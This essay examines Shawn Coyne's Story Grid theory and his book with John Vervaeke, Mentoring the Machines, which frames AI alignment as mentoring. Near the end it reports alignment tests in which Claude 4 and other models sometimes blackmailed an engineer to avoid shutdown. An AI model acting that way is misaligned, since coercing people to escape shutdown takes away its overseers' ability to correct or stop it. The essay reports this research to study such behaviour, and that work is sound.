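# Shawn Coyne on AI as a story of mentors and machines

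## Coyne's theory of story and how it entered a book about AI

Shawn Coyne is an American editor and publisher who created Story Grid, a method for analysing, editing and teaching stories, and founded the company of the same name. With John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, he wrote *Mentoring the Machines* (2023), a serialised book about artificial intelligence for general readers. They ask people to think of advanced AI systems as developing beings who need guidance, much as children do. They present this as a way to approach the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act consistently with human values and flourishing.

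Coyne came to AI from publishing. He brought three decades of practice at making difficult material readable, and a general theory of the structure and purpose of narrative that he calls Simulation Synthesis Theory.

### A biologist turns to narrative

Coyne earned a biology degree from Harvard in 1986. According to the biography that accompanies his publishing manifesto, *Story Grid Universe*, he did his thesis research in a toxicology laboratory, and his findings later inspired a paper by two other scientists on a DNA repair enzyme in yeast. He had hoped to become a biochemist but, as he said in a launch talk for the AI book (automatically transcribed on the website Petersonsphere), he didn't like the lab. He went back to narrative, his first love, and kept the scientific point of view.

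Coyne entered publishing in 1991. In an interview with the physicist and podcaster Brian Keating, also on Petersonsphere, he recalled expecting somebody to hand him "the keys to the car", meaning a known procedure for making a story better. There wasn't one, so he started again from Aristotle. He later ran a publishing house, Rugged Land, until 2007, then worked as a literary agent and co-founded a second house, Black Irish Books, in 2011. According to Story Grid, he published *The Story Grid: What Good Editors Know* in 2015 and launched a podcast to go with it, and a teaching business grew around them.

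In the launch talk, Coyne described narrative as a process that enables people to solve problems. Story Grid's *Trinity* (2021), a set of slides for a three-day seminar, lists these problems as how, in a world that keeps changing, to survive, to thrive, and to find meaning in doing either. On this view, a story is a kind of rehearsal in which the audience watches someone else choose under pressure and sees what that person loses by the choice.

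Story Grid's slides place the origin of storytelling about 70,000 years ago, when, according to the Toba catastrophe theory, humanity shrank to some 10,000 people. They include the hypothesis that the survivors were "Story nerds", people unusually good at reflecting on the past and using it to project a future. Nobody has any record of what those people told one another, so this account is closer to a founding myth than to evidence. The more modest claim, that stories carry knowledge about how to act, doesn't depend on it.

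Coyne assembled the theory largely from older accounts of story structure. He uses Aristotle's *Poetics* and *The Technique of the Drama* by Gustav Freytag, the nineteenth-century German writer who charted the rise and fall of a play's action. He also uses *The Hero with a Thousand Faces*, in which the mythologist Joseph Campbell traced a single heroic journey through the myths of many cultures, and *Story* by the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee, whom Coyne once represented as an agent. He also draws on contemporary cognitive science, cybernetics, evolutionary theory, pragmatist philosophy, Jung's psychology, and the fighter pilot John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The clearest influence on the finished theory is Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948 and who, Coyne said in the launch talk, "really got me going".

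### The Five Commandments

Coyne sets out the core of his method in a short primer, *Story Grid 101* (Story Grid, 2020). He describes a story as a set of nested units. The smallest is the beat, often a brief moment in which a character changes tactics. Beats combine into scenes, scenes into sequences and acts, and these into the whole story. Every unit has to change a "universal human value" such as life, love, justice or knowledge, each of which has an opposite. If a scene leaves all such values unchanged, it doesn't work as a scene.

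The change follows a fixed pattern, which Story Grid calls the Five Commandments. Coyne finds all five in the first scene of L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*:

- **Inciting incident:** something upsets the balance and gives the characters a goal. A cyclone approaches a one-room farmhouse in Kansas.
- **Turning point:** an unexpected complication defeats the first plan. Dorothy is making for the cellar when her dog, Toto, jumps out of her arms.
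- **Crisis:** the complication forces a choice. If Dorothy goes back she puts herself in danger, and if she doesn't, Toto is certain to die.
- **Climax:** the character decides and acts. Dorothy rescues Toto.
- **Resolution:** the world responds. The cyclone lifts the house off the ground with both of them inside.

The value at stake has moved from life to possible death. Toto's leap creates a crisis in which Dorothy chooses to face the danger, so the scene is about her decision and not only the weather. Coyne recognises two sorts of crisis. Dorothy faces the first, a "best bad choice" between two evils. The second is a choice between "irreconcilable goods", where what is good for one party is bad for another. The same five steps are supposed to recur at every scale, so that a whole novel has its own inciting incident and crisis.

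This is clearly useful as a test for editors, because it makes a writer say what a scene changes and who chose it, but it is harder to assess as a theory of all stories. Coyne writes of a single structure that transcends time and cultures, but the primer works through three English-language novels: Baum's, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Silence of the Lambs*. The list of values is also very flexible. In the second scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, the value moves from "Resentful" to "Delighted", and with labels that loose, an analyst can find a value shift in almost any scene that holds a reader's interest.

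### Three levels, and an attempt to measure them

Story Grid also describes how a story reaches its audience, and here it draws on Shannon's model of communication, which has a sender, a code, a channel, a receiver, and noise. In Story Grid's version, the storyteller starts with an idea to transmit. A narrator encodes it as a simulation, in which invented characters act in an invented world. The simulation passes through a channel, such as a novel or a film, to an audience member, who decodes it, picks out what is relevant and compares it with their own view of the world.

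The signal travels on three planes. "On the surface" is what is happening now, "above the surface" is the character's life so far, and "beyond the surface" is what is true for all time. Story Grid associates these planes with the transfer of energy, information and meaning, and says a story must first excite its audience, then intrigue them, then give them meaning.

Coyne explained this more plainly to Keating. His son had asked ChatGPT to write a story about a boy made of concrete, and Coyne found the result pedestrian because it had only surface changes, with no change of mind and no spiritual change. He was judging the chatbots of the time, and his criticism doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. The three levels are essentially action, its effect on someone's understanding, and its meaning. In the Oz story, a cyclone carries a girl away, she gains maturity and control over her own life,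 and the reader comes away with the idea that people find life's meaning when they take charge of their lives and keep trying to get home. The last two points come from Coyne's primer, but matching them to the levels is an inference.

Story Grid also tries to put numbers on this. In its slides, it argues that stories, unlike Wittgenstein's example of games, share an essence, so a methodical observer can measure them. In an analysis of *The Hobbit*, it scores each beat using a series of labels. The first label marks the incoming energy as "enlivening" if it opens up an agent's choices, or "depleting" if it closes them down. Other labels cover the energy's source and strength. Tolkien's opening description of the comfortable hobbit-hole scores 9, and the passage on the respectable Bagginses, who never have adventures, scores −7. Gandalf's arrival scores 324.

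Those figures look more like measurements than they are. Gandalf's arrival and the hobbit-hole get identical labels except for degree, which is "additive" for the hole and "exponential" for the wizard, so the difference between 9 and 324 depends on one editor's judgement of one label. The scores would mean something if trained readers reliably chose the same label, but otherwise they only record an opinion. The appeal to Shannon has a similar gap. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his 1948 theory because an engineer can send a message accurately without knowing what it is about. Coyne added the step from bits to meaning himself, so it needs separate support.

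### From a video essay to a book

The collaboration began with a different project, a book based on Vervaeke's video lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. Vervaeke was talking to publishers, and Coyne told him that he wouldn't make it a bestseller but wanted to make it "a permanent seller". This won Vervaeke over, and he told Keating that Coyne's theory of narrative had by then greatly influenced him.

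OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. On 16 April, in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A*, Vervaeke (2023) told viewers that he had spent three weeks preparing a response and hoped to give it the next day. The response was a video essay on the scientific, philosophical and spiritual significance of the new machines. Coyne thought the essay was important but pitched at an academic level, and he contacted Vervaeke almost immediately, offering to make it accessible by "stepping it down without dumbing it down". Vervaeke had disliked the results of similar offers from other people, so he was doubtful until Coyne showed him a manuscript of the first part.

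Coyne handles most of the narrative, metaphors and analogies, while Vervaeke keeps track of the argument and its scientific merit. Coyne also came up with the title, based on the parent and child comparison in Vervaeke's essay. He told Keating that the book's four parts copy the essay's structure too. The central comparison and overall plan therefore started with Vervaeke, not with Coyne's theory of story. Coyne recast them for lay readers and planned to add a layer of his own.

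### The planned stack of three theories

That layer belonged to the third part, *Thresholds*, which covers the stages by which machines might become conscious, rational and wise. In the Petersonsphere transcript of the launch talk, Coyne describes a "three level ontology" of relevance realization, predictive processing and, at the top, Simulation Synthesis Theory.

Relevance realization is Vervaeke's term for the way a mind picks out what matters from far more information than it could search. Even in an ordinary room, a person has far too many details to notice, memories to recall and possible actions to check each one for relevance. Instead, the mind ignores nearly everything, and what is left seems obvious. AI researchers ran into this as the frame problem when they tried to build machines and found, as Vervaeke put it to Keating, that there is "no physics of obviousness" to work from.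 The shortcut can fail, because the mind may screen out exactly what it needed. Vervaeke concludes that the processes that make people intelligent also make them permanently prone to self-deception.

Predictive processing is a theory of the brain that owes much to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, another of Coyne's acknowledged influences. It holds that the brain constantly predicts upcoming sensory input, then uses the errors either to correct the prediction or to act so that it comes true. Vervaeke had already worked with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller on combining this theory with relevance realization, in a project that the University of Toronto lists as *Relevance Realization in Predictive Organisms*. One reason to combine them is that a creature that predicts everything still has to determine which of its errors are worth correcting.

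How Simulation Synthesis Theory would build on these has to be partly reconstructed, but Story Grid's slides give strong hints. They break the Five Commandments down into a loop between an agent and its surroundings. Unexpected energy comes in, its effects build up, the agent's options narrow to two, the agent acts, and the surroundings change in response. Before the loop starts, a filter diverts whatever the agent can handle automatically or considers irrelevant into a "moat", and only what is unknown, relevant and threatening is processed further. This is close to relevance realization followed by a prediction error. The slides also mention the "4Ps of Knowledge", which fits the four kinds of knowing that Vervaeke teaches (propositional, procedural, perspectival and participatory). Two years before the AI book, then, Coyne's theory of story was already a theory of agents and shared some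 of Vervaeke's vocabulary.

The top layer presumably adds the simulation. Coyne told Keating that storytelling is worth doing even for people who never publish, because it means running a script in the mind and asking what-if questions. A predictive-processing theorist could reply that brains that predict also imagine possible futures, so no further theory is needed to explain this. Coyne's best answer would probably be that a story also ranks outcomes by the values at stake and centers on a choice. Vervaeke called Coyne's framework one of the best worked-out accounts of narrative he had come across. He is well placed to judge, but he is also Coyne's co-author, and Coyne is his publisher.

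### Four parts, two of them in print

Coyne chose to publish in instalments, as Dickens did and as Stephen King did with *The Green Mile*, so that each part could keep up with a fast-moving field. The writer Meghan Daum (2024), who had both men on her podcast, described the result as technically one book in four parts. The timetable given in the launch talk was short and ended with a complete volume in December 2023.

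| Part | Subject | Planned for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Orientation* | How to think about AI | 1 August 2023 | Out since 30 July 2023, 114 pages |
| 2. *Origins* | The history behind AI | 5 September 2023 | Out since 2023, 120 pages |
| 3. *Thresholds* | Stages machines might pass through | October 2023 | No sign of publication |
| 4. *Alignment* | The authors' recommendations | November 2023 | No sign of publication |

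The first two parts have been published. Booksellers stock *Orientation*, READO's *Mentoring the Machines* page gives the length of *Origins*, and Vervaeke mentions that both are out in Petersonsphere's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, the transcript of a discussion with the philosopher D. C. Schindler and the artist Jonathan Pageau. Coyne was still writing the third part, *Thresholds*, in the Keating interview, released in March 2024, and remarked that the story he had to tell was getting ever more complex. Open Library's *Mentoring the Machines* (2023) record lists two editions of the third part, but an automatic import created that record on 18 July 2023, before even the first part was out, so it shows only that the part was planned. *Thresholds* does not seem to be on sale or to have any reader reviews, and there is no sign of *Alignment*. A late and quiet release of either remains possible.

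The gap is awkward because Coyne meant to apply his theory of story to the development of machines in *Thresholds*, and both authors meant to say what people should do about it in *Alignment*. The available evidence on both subjects is mostly what they have said in talks and interviews.

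## The mentor: who guides whom

In Story Grid's scheme, a mentor prepares another character for a trial and gives them what they need to face it. The mentor is part of Campbell's heroic journey, and Coyne tends to teach the role by example. In *Hero’s Journey Archetypes*, a 2019 episode of Story Grid's podcast, he helps his business partner Tim Grahl repair an unfinished novel whose heroine, Jesse, has to win a contest called the threshing. Grahl could not immediately say who Jesse's mentor was, and Coyne treated that as a fault in the book.

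They settled on a man named Harry. Coyne compares him to Mr. Miyagi, the karate teacher in *The Karate Kid*. He likes that Harry turns up late, keeps his distance and has business of his own, so the reader can't be sure he is on Jesse's side. Grahl had cut a moment in which Harry softened and encouraged Jesse, and found that the one time Harry does show support now matters much more.

Coyne also insists that a mentor has to want something. Harry belongs to a resistance movement against the president, Marcus, so he wants Jesse to win in a particular way and won't say anything that would interfere with that. An archetype also doesn't have to stay with a single character. Grahl thinks another character is Jesse's mentor over the whole novel, and Coyne agrees. Several people can share the mentor's job, which suits a book whose authors want a whole fellowship of ordinary people to take it on.

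### Parents, teachers and masters

In the same episode, Coyne compares a character named Ernst to a parent whose children never worry about heat or food. Ernst talks to Jesse over a communications link while she competes and tells her that everything will be okay. Coyne says that growing up means learning to manage without that reassurance, so he wants Ernst to desert Jesse at the critical moment. Harry offers hardly any comfort of this kind.

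Helping Writers Become Authors' *Archetypal Character Arcs, Pt. 21* traces the word "mentor" to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus leaves for Troy and entrusts his house and his son's education to a man named Mentor. The original mentor was standing in for an absent father. This is a slightly awkward precedent for AI, because humans made the pupil and so are hardly standing in for someone else.

Vervaeke told Brian Keating, in an interview on Petersonsphere, that mentoring is a "weird combination" of teaching and therapy. He has taught for thirty years, and former students write to him that they have forgotten most of the content but that he taught them how to think and how to care. A teacher can do a decent job by conveying information, but a mentor also has to be an example of something. Coyne has moved his own business, Story Grid, in this direction. It now gives students a small piece of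 instruction, has them try it and responds quickly, instead of lecturing for 19 weeks and setting an exam. Before Coyne recommended the role of mentor to anyone else, the sales page for Story Grid's writing course *HEROIC JOURNEY 2.0* was already introducing him as "Your Mentor for the Journey".

The most important contrast in the AI book is between a mentor and a master. Like a master, Harry has plans for Jesse, but his plans only work if she becomes able to act for herself, while a master needs the servant to stay a servant. The publisher's blurb, reproduced in AbeBooks' listing for the first part of the book, *The Sane and Sensible, Big Picture “Commons” Sense View of AI*, attacks the "self-appointed masters" who are racing to own thinking machines.

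### The choice of title

Titles like "the war of AI" came up for the book before Coyne thought of mentoring. He started from Vervaeke's comparison, so the mentor of the title is partly the parent in that comparison, recast as a figure from Coyne's trade. Coyne told Keating only that the machines are intelligent beings who could become "even perhaps better than we are". That may be why he changed the parent to a mentor, since a mentor expects the pupil to move on.

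In Coyne's theory, the choice of story matters a good deal because people model their behaviour on characters. His guide *Action Story* (Story Grid, 2020) holds that they copy characters who got what they needed and avoid the mistakes of those who didn't. Someone who thinks of AI as a war will look for an enemy and a way to win, while someone who thinks of it as mentoring will ask what the pupil needs.

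The packaging is less consistent than the title. The subtitle is about "surviving" the impact of AI, and the covers imitate the scene in Stanley Kubrick's *2001* in which an astronaut climbs inside the ship's computer to shut it down. Coyne finds the scene chilling and brilliantly shot, and it makes a striking cover, but it is an odd choice for a book that asks people to look after machines.

### The argument from mutual care

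Coyne makes the case for mentoring in one quick passage of the launch talk, as transcribed on Petersonsphere. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems may become persons of a new kind.
2. Young persons are vulnerable, and the way others treat them shapes what they become.
3. If people want these beings to care for them, they need to care for these beings.
4. So people should help them through the stages of their development and not use them as "personal servants".

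Coyne says he took this from Vervaeke's work, but the idea of care being returned seems to be more his own. New Savanna's *an interesting video about implications* (2023), a sceptical blogger's notes on the first half hour of Vervaeke's video essay, quotes Vervaeke warning against coding in rules and values. Vervaeke wants people to be able to answer this question instead: "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?" The question is about the machines' own good, whether or not humans get anything back.

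**Is there anyone to mentor?** Coyne and Vervaeke both say that present AI systems are not agents. Vervaeke told Keating that they have no selves and no world to live in, and he argues in *What AI Can Never Be* that language models lack embodiment and caring. Coyne treats ChatGPT as a tool. He told Keating that he uses it to check his propositions while writing the AI book and finds it a wonderful resource. If ChatGPT is not an agent, he isn't mistreating anyone. But on his own view, the tool could at some point become a pupil, and a company that earns money from the tool has a financial reason to be slow to notice.

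Vervaeke replies that researchers first have to work out what a system is, including whether it is intelligent for itself or merely imitating intelligence, and that the answer then guides how people should develop it. This is sensible, but it means the mentoring frame is not yet much help in deciding how to treat any particular system. For now, people can only prepare themselves, and Vervaeke ends his lecture on this point, saying that people who want wise machines must first become wiser themselves.

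A weaker version of the frame doesn't need an agent. According to Kirkus Reviews, the machine-learning pioneer De Kai argues in *Raising AI* (2025) that artificial brains learn people's biases by mirroring their behaviour and culture, and that ethical models need nurturing as children do. This seems right, but a language model learns much more from the written record of how people treat each other than from how anyone treats the model, so kindness to it would be a small part of its upbringing.

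**Upbringing may not work on such a mind.** It works on children partly because they imitate, want approval and attach themselves to whoever looks after them, all before anyone can reason with them. Vervaeke told Keating that a general intelligence wouldn't need humanity's evolutionary history, though it would have to maintain itself and so have real needs. But needs aren't enough to make a creature teachable. A cuckoo chick is young, vulnerable and hungry, yet it never becomes one of the birds that work so hard to raise it.

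Vervaeke can answer part of this. In the notes on New Savanna, he distinguishes intelligence, which is a capacity, from rationality, which is learned, so there would at least be something to teach. In the later discussion with D. C. Schindler and Jonathan Pageau, also on Petersonsphere, he adds that rational machines would have to recognise and correct one another, and so would have to be cultural beings. Social life might then do for machines some of what instinct does for children. But the culture would be largely the machines' own, with humans as one influence among several.

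Coyne's advice on Ernst runs into the same problem. He suggests making Ernst an orphan, because people without a family will do anything to get one, and having Marcus win him over with something like a father's attention. Coyne was only talking about a novel. Applied to AI, his advice would be a good reason to worry about who reaches a young machine first, but only if the machine longs for a family as an orphan does, and it might not.

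Pageau goes further and calls the comparison with children wrong. (The transcript has no speaker labels, but the order of speakers points to him.) He argues that what comes out of human nature is different from what humans make, which can only derive from them. He therefore expects AI either to increase some people's power or to live as a parasite on human consciousness. The argument rests on a hierarchy of being that many readers won't accept. A more modest point doesn't depend on that hierarchy. Parents don't choose their children's motives, whereas the makers of a machine have at least some control over what it is trained to pursue. If they get that badly wrong, it is hard to see how a kind upbringing would correct it.

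**Would machines return the care?** Coyne says that people need to care for the machines if they want care in return, which leaves open whether human care is enough. Vervaeke concedes that it might not be, and told Keating that there are "no guarantees" with children. But he argues that programming comes with no guarantee either, because a sufficiently complex system may reorganise itself in ways its programmers can't foresee. He would rather rely on values that the machine has made its own. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Families can live with the risk because one badly brought-up child does limited harm and the rest of society can contain it. A powerful AI system could do far more damage, and its owners could run many copies of it.

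There is also something uncomfortable about caring for someone in order to be cared for. Coyne describes the feeling of being offered a favour by someone who isn't really acting in one's interest, and says that people get better at spotting this as they mature. A clever pupil could presumably spot it too. Harry suggests resolving this by letting a mentor have his own aims, provided that the pupil's good is really among them. But then the case for mentoring can't rest on what humans hope to get out of it.

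### The newcomer on the street

Near the end of the launch talk, Coyne makes a different comparison. He says everyone knows what to do when a new person moves into the neighbourhood. People greet the newcomer, explain how they do things there ("Garbage goes out on Wednesday," one of the two men adds) and ask what the newcomer thinks.

This is friendlier than the comparison with a child, and it implies quite a different relationship. Neighbours have hardly any of the authority that parents have over a small child, and they owe each other ordinary decency rather than years of work. The newcomer also arrives with a character already formed and can argue about the local customs from the first day, whereas a toddler can object to the household's rules but isn't expected to help set them.

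Coyne compares the machine both to a child and to a new neighbour without remarking on the difference, which matters a great deal for AI. People may correct, restrict and overrule a child for its own good, but they need a better reason to do this to a neighbour. The child could grow up and become a neighbour, but then somebody would have to decide when the machine has come of age. Coyne is also rather optimistic in saying that people know intuitively how to treat newcomers, since many neighbourhoods have treated human newcomers badly.

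The comparison does have the advantage that it doesn't assume the newcomer came out of human nature, so Pageau's objection to calling machines children has less force against it. But it does need the newcomer to have some reason to accept the local rules. People who move house usually have one, because they have to live with the neighbours and can't easily overpower them.

### When the pupil overtakes the teacher

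In most stories, the mentor and the hero are different characters, and the hero faces the crisis and makes the choice. If humans are the mentors, then AI would seem to be the hero. That fits poorly with a book about how people will survive, in which people make the important decisions.

Coyne's editing practice suggests that humans could be both mentors in the machine's story and protagonists in their own, though he doesn't apply it to AI. While working on a fantasy novel of almost 300,000 words, he wrote out fifteen main scenes for each critical character from that character's point of view, covering the Five Commandments once each for the beginning, middle and end. This gives a mentor a complete story too. *Mentors in fiction*, from the novelists' organisation NINC, gives the example of *Good Will Hunting*, in which the therapist Sean Maguire reaches his young patient, Will, by talking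 about his own wife's life and death. Sean's grief is part of the film even though the story is Will's.

The ending is harder to fix. Script Magazine's *SPECS &amp; THE CITY* observes that a mentor must eventually give up the role, sometimes by leaving the story entirely, so that the hero can step forward. Obi-Wan Kenobi does this in *Star Wars*, and in Grahl's novel somebody takes Harry away. Readers can accept such exits because the mentor is one person and the hero usually goes on to protect the community they share. If the mentor is humanity, its exit is an alarming prospect, and the hero has no one else to protect.

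Coyne accepts that the pupils may become better than their teachers. In the discussion with Schindler and Pageau, Vervaeke hopes that enlightened machines would help people become enlightened too, since enlightened humans have historically helped others. He also allows that the machines might simply leave, like the AI in the film *Her*, though he thinks this less likely. Another speaker joked that they might ask *us* to leave. This is a reasonable objection, because the historical cases are all human and nobody knows whether machines would behave the same way.

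The parent has an advantage over the mentor here, because parents don't have to leave when their children outgrow them, and many eventually depend on those children. "Care for them if we want them to care for us" makes most sense as a hope about old age.

### Turing's child and Hinton's mother

The idea of raising a machine is much older than the book. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that researchers build a simple child machine and educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be fairly easy to program. The teacher would use rewards, punishments and plainer ways of giving instructions, and would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

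Turing wanted to create intelligence, and he didn't ask whether the machine would care about its teachers or what they owed it. His experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another to see if it did better. It would be wrong to raise human children this way. Turing was more explicit than Coyne about instincts, though. He compared the machine's initial structure to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, so the machine's makers would have to find by trial and error what a human child inherits from evolution.

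Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, reversed the family roles, with AI as the mother and humans as the baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. A baby and its mother were the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

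Hinton and Coyne disagree less than it first appears, because Coyne has in mind a young system that people can still influence, and Hinton one that has already overtaken them. Their deeper difference is over where care comes from. Coyne thinks it grows out of being cared for, whereas Hinton wants it in place from the start, as an instinct. Such an instinct would deal directly with the problem of the cuckoo, since a mother looks after her baby without first having been raised well by it. But Hinton said he didn't know how to build one.

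Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her point is reasonable, since a baby with a good mother is safe but has little say in what happens. Coyne's neighbours would keep more independence, even living next door to someone far more capable, as long as the newcomer kept accepting the rules of the street.

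## The turning point and the arc of change

A mentor usually appears because a trial is coming, and Coyne and Vervaeke think humanity has reached that point with AI. *Origins*, the second part of their book, covers how it got there. The publisher's description, which READO reproduces, presents this history as the breaking of three codes. In 1945, "our species cracked nature's energy code" and gained the atomic bomb. In 1953, it broke the information code by discovering the structure of DNA. In 1956, a few ambitious researchers spent part of the summer trying to break the last code, the human mind. This must be the Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers coined the term "artificial intelligence". One of them was Claude Shannon, whose theory of communication Coyne later built into Story Grid.

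### Three doors

In *A Breakthrough*, an undated excerpt from the book in his newsletter, Coyne begins with the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote up a design for an electronic computer in June 1945. Coyne divides the design into input and output, memory, and a central processor, and pairs each with a secret of nature. Ideal input and output would depend on knowing how energy moves in and out of matter, ideal memory on knowing how living cells store information, and an ideal processor on knowing how minds make meaning. He pictures these secrets behind three doors. The first atomic test, Trinity, opened the door to energy and matter on 16 July 1945. James Watson and Francis Crick opened the door to cellular information on 25 April 1953, with help from Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins that Coyne calls indispensable. The excerpt ends at the third door, which holds the secret of how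 minds make meaning.

A story also carries energy, information and meaning on Story Grid's three planes, so Coyne has given twentieth-century science much the same structure as a novel. That makes his account easy to remember, but it is weak as a history of computing. Engineers didn't need to split the atom to get data in and out of a machine, and a computer that stored its own program was running in Manchester by June 1948, nearly five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. (Coyne also wrongly calls DNA a protein.) The doors work better as a picture of growing power. On that reading, the bomb and the double helix are earlier cases of people acquiring a power before deciding what to do with it, rather than steps that led to AI.

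### The bomb, the collapse and the fire

In the launch talk, Coyne recalled that Vervaeke had compared the arrival of AI to the atomic bomb, and added that it was "probably even bigger than that". Vervaeke agreed, and compared it to the collapse of Bronze Age civilisation around 1200 BC, when several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean fell and Greece lost the use of writing. Coyne described the wish to build machines wiser than people as "a desire to reach the heavens". Both men called it Promethean, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, gave it to humans and suffered for it.

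The comparisons all make AI sound enormous, but they differ on who is responsible. A government ordered the bomb, and a few identifiable people decided to use it. Prometheus acted alone and knew he was breaking the rules. Nobody chose the Bronze Age collapse, and historians still argue over how much to blame drought, invasion, earthquakes and broken trade. If AI is like the collapse, it may be a mistake to look for the person who will make the decisive choice. Together, the comparisons seem meant to describe an event as large as the collapse in which people have as much control as they had over the bomb.

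Coyne already had a story in which humanity nearly goes extinct and comes out changed. In Story Grid's account of the Toba catastrophe, the survivors feel guilty about being alive. They relieve the guilt by honouring those whose sacrifices saved the species, and their memorials become the first stories. These stories share a pattern that Story Grid calls the Heroic Journey 2.0.

Applied to AI, the transformation arc would start with a species that can't resist breaking codes and end with one that looks after what it has made. This is an inference from the two books, since Coyne doesn't set out the arc in those terms. It also fits awkwardly with the Toba story, in which most people die in a catastrophe and the survivors learn from it afterward. The AI book asks its readers to change before a catastrophe happens, which characters in fiction rarely do.

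### Prediction and choice

Changing first only makes sense if the future is still open, and Coyne and Vervaeke's idea of a threshold is meant to keep it open. In the Keating interview on Petersonsphere, Vervaeke says he dislikes forecasts based on a single rising curve, because people are very bad at extending exponential trends. He would rather identify "choice points". His main example is whether to give machines bodies. He says this won't simply happen, "the way the earth orbits the sun", because somebody would have to mine the metals, transport them and commit a great deal of money.

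He then asks why people might want to give machines bodies. If they never do, then on his view of embodiment the machines won't really care about anything, and people will have to hope that the programming holds. If they do, the machines may become genuine agents, which could learn to care about what is true and good but might not.

This is quite close to a crisis in Story Grid's sense. Someone who fears both kinds of machine faces a best bad choice, while someone who wants machines to be fully controllable and also to have their own values faces two goods that may be irreconcilable. But Dorothy has to decide before the cyclone arrives, and she decides alone. The question of machine bodies has no deadline, and the "we" who are supposed to settle it are billions of people and a number of competing companies. A robotics firm might build better bodies just because customers want useful robots.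 Enough decisions like that could take everyone across the threshold without anybody having asked whether machines should have needs.

The idea still involves prediction. "If we embody them, they may come to care" is a conditional forecast, and people need some idea of how likely it is before they can choose sensibly. Vervaeke adds the condition, which forecasters who only extrapolate from current trends tend to leave out.

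Coyne uses "threshold" more loosely than Vervaeke does. In the launch talk, thresholds are stages in the machines' development. At the end of the Keating interview, he says of the future of publishing, "I can't predict what will happen, but something's going to happen". He likens this to a threshold too, but here it is a coming event that nobody in particular is choosing. Vervaeke's version is more useful to a reader because it at least identifies something to decide.

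### Five steps through one episode

Coyne doesn't seem to have applied the Five Commandments to AI's recent history. The following is only an illustration of how that might go, using an episode at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode from the inside.

- **Inciting incident:** in fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.
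- **Turning point:** the obvious plan is to train Claude on similar scenarios in which it behaves well. Some 10,000 examples only reduce its rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Better-reasoned examples get it down to about 3%, but the improvement doesn't carry over to a broader set of tests.
- **Crisis:** Anthropic can keep this fix, which spoils the test as a warning sign, or give up an easy good score and look for training that works more widely.
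- **Climax:** it turns to quite different material, including conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.
- **Resolution:** Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the original tests, though the researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried.

The story structure fits fairly well, and the value at stake moves part of the way from distrust to trust. The crisis was the hardest element to fit, because there was probably no single moment when someone had to choose between two options. The researchers describe trying many sets of training data, and Anthropic did use the test-like scenarios on two models it released.

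The cause they settled on isn't dramatic either. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety exercises were chats in which the model had no tools, so the exercises gave it little guidance for acting on its own. One thing that helped was adding descriptions of tools to the old exercises, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

### The two stories Coyne rejects

In the launch talk, Coyne objects to two stories people tell about AI as a whole. In one, the machines will destroy everything, so the state has to stop them from ever existing. In the other, they are the greatest tools ever made, everyone will get rich, and people should join the gold rush.

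Coyne calls both camps foolish. He thinks each attends to one side of a question that needs science, philosophy and spirituality together. He also thinks they send people to the state or the market for an answer that has to come from the commons. And he distrusts the people telling these stories, who he says "have an agenda". Vervaeke separately objects that both camps rely on the curves he dislikes.

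Coyne dismisses the first story too quickly. People who expect disaster usually want somebody to prevent it, so they believe in a choice as much as he does, and having an agenda doesn't make them wrong. Coyne and Vervaeke also share much of their fear. Vervaeke ends the same talk by warning of a "huge iceberg" ahead, and says that leaving AI to the forces now driving it could end in humanity's self-destruction. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about the remedy.

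The publisher promotes the first part of the book with a different story. The blurb on AbeBooks describes the leaders of the AI industry as "gambling with our future", then turns to how "we" should confront them. This story has heroes and villains, and it is much simpler than anything Vervaeke says about choice points.

### What a story leaves out

In a talk quoted on the website Farnam Street, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that anyone telling a story of good against evil should imagine "lowering your I.Q. by ten points or more". He isn't serious about the number, but the warning applies to the blurb. Although some people in AI may well be reckless, no villain caused the gap in Claude 4's safety training, and replacing everyone in charge with nicer people wouldn't have closed it.

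Stories also tend to have one hero, a decisive moment and an ending. AI development has thousands of researchers, several governments, and companies that react to one another, and so far it has no ending, so its turning point is hard to identify. The Dartmouth workshop looks like one because of what came later. If the field had failed, the workshop would be an obscure summer meeting. Nobody can yet tell which of today's events will look decisive, and perhaps none will. People who are waiting for a climax may overlook a long run of small decisions that matter more.

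The best reply is that people can't act on a problem they can't picture. Some of Anthropic's researchers appear to agree. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". A report on missing tool-use data would have been closer to the cause, but hardly anyone would have remembered it. Cowen more or less concedes the point, joking that listeners could accuse him of only telling stories about people who think too much in stories.

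This seems right as a defence of telling stories to get attention, but it's a weaker defence of using them to decide what to do. The blackmail scene makes most people think of a scheming machine, and someone with only that picture in mind would be unlikely to check whether the safety exercises included any tools.

### When the audience is a machine

Coyne holds that people model their behaviour on characters. Several experiments in 2026 examined whether language models, which learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction, do something similar. Coyne doesn't make this connection himself, and the researchers weren't testing his theory.

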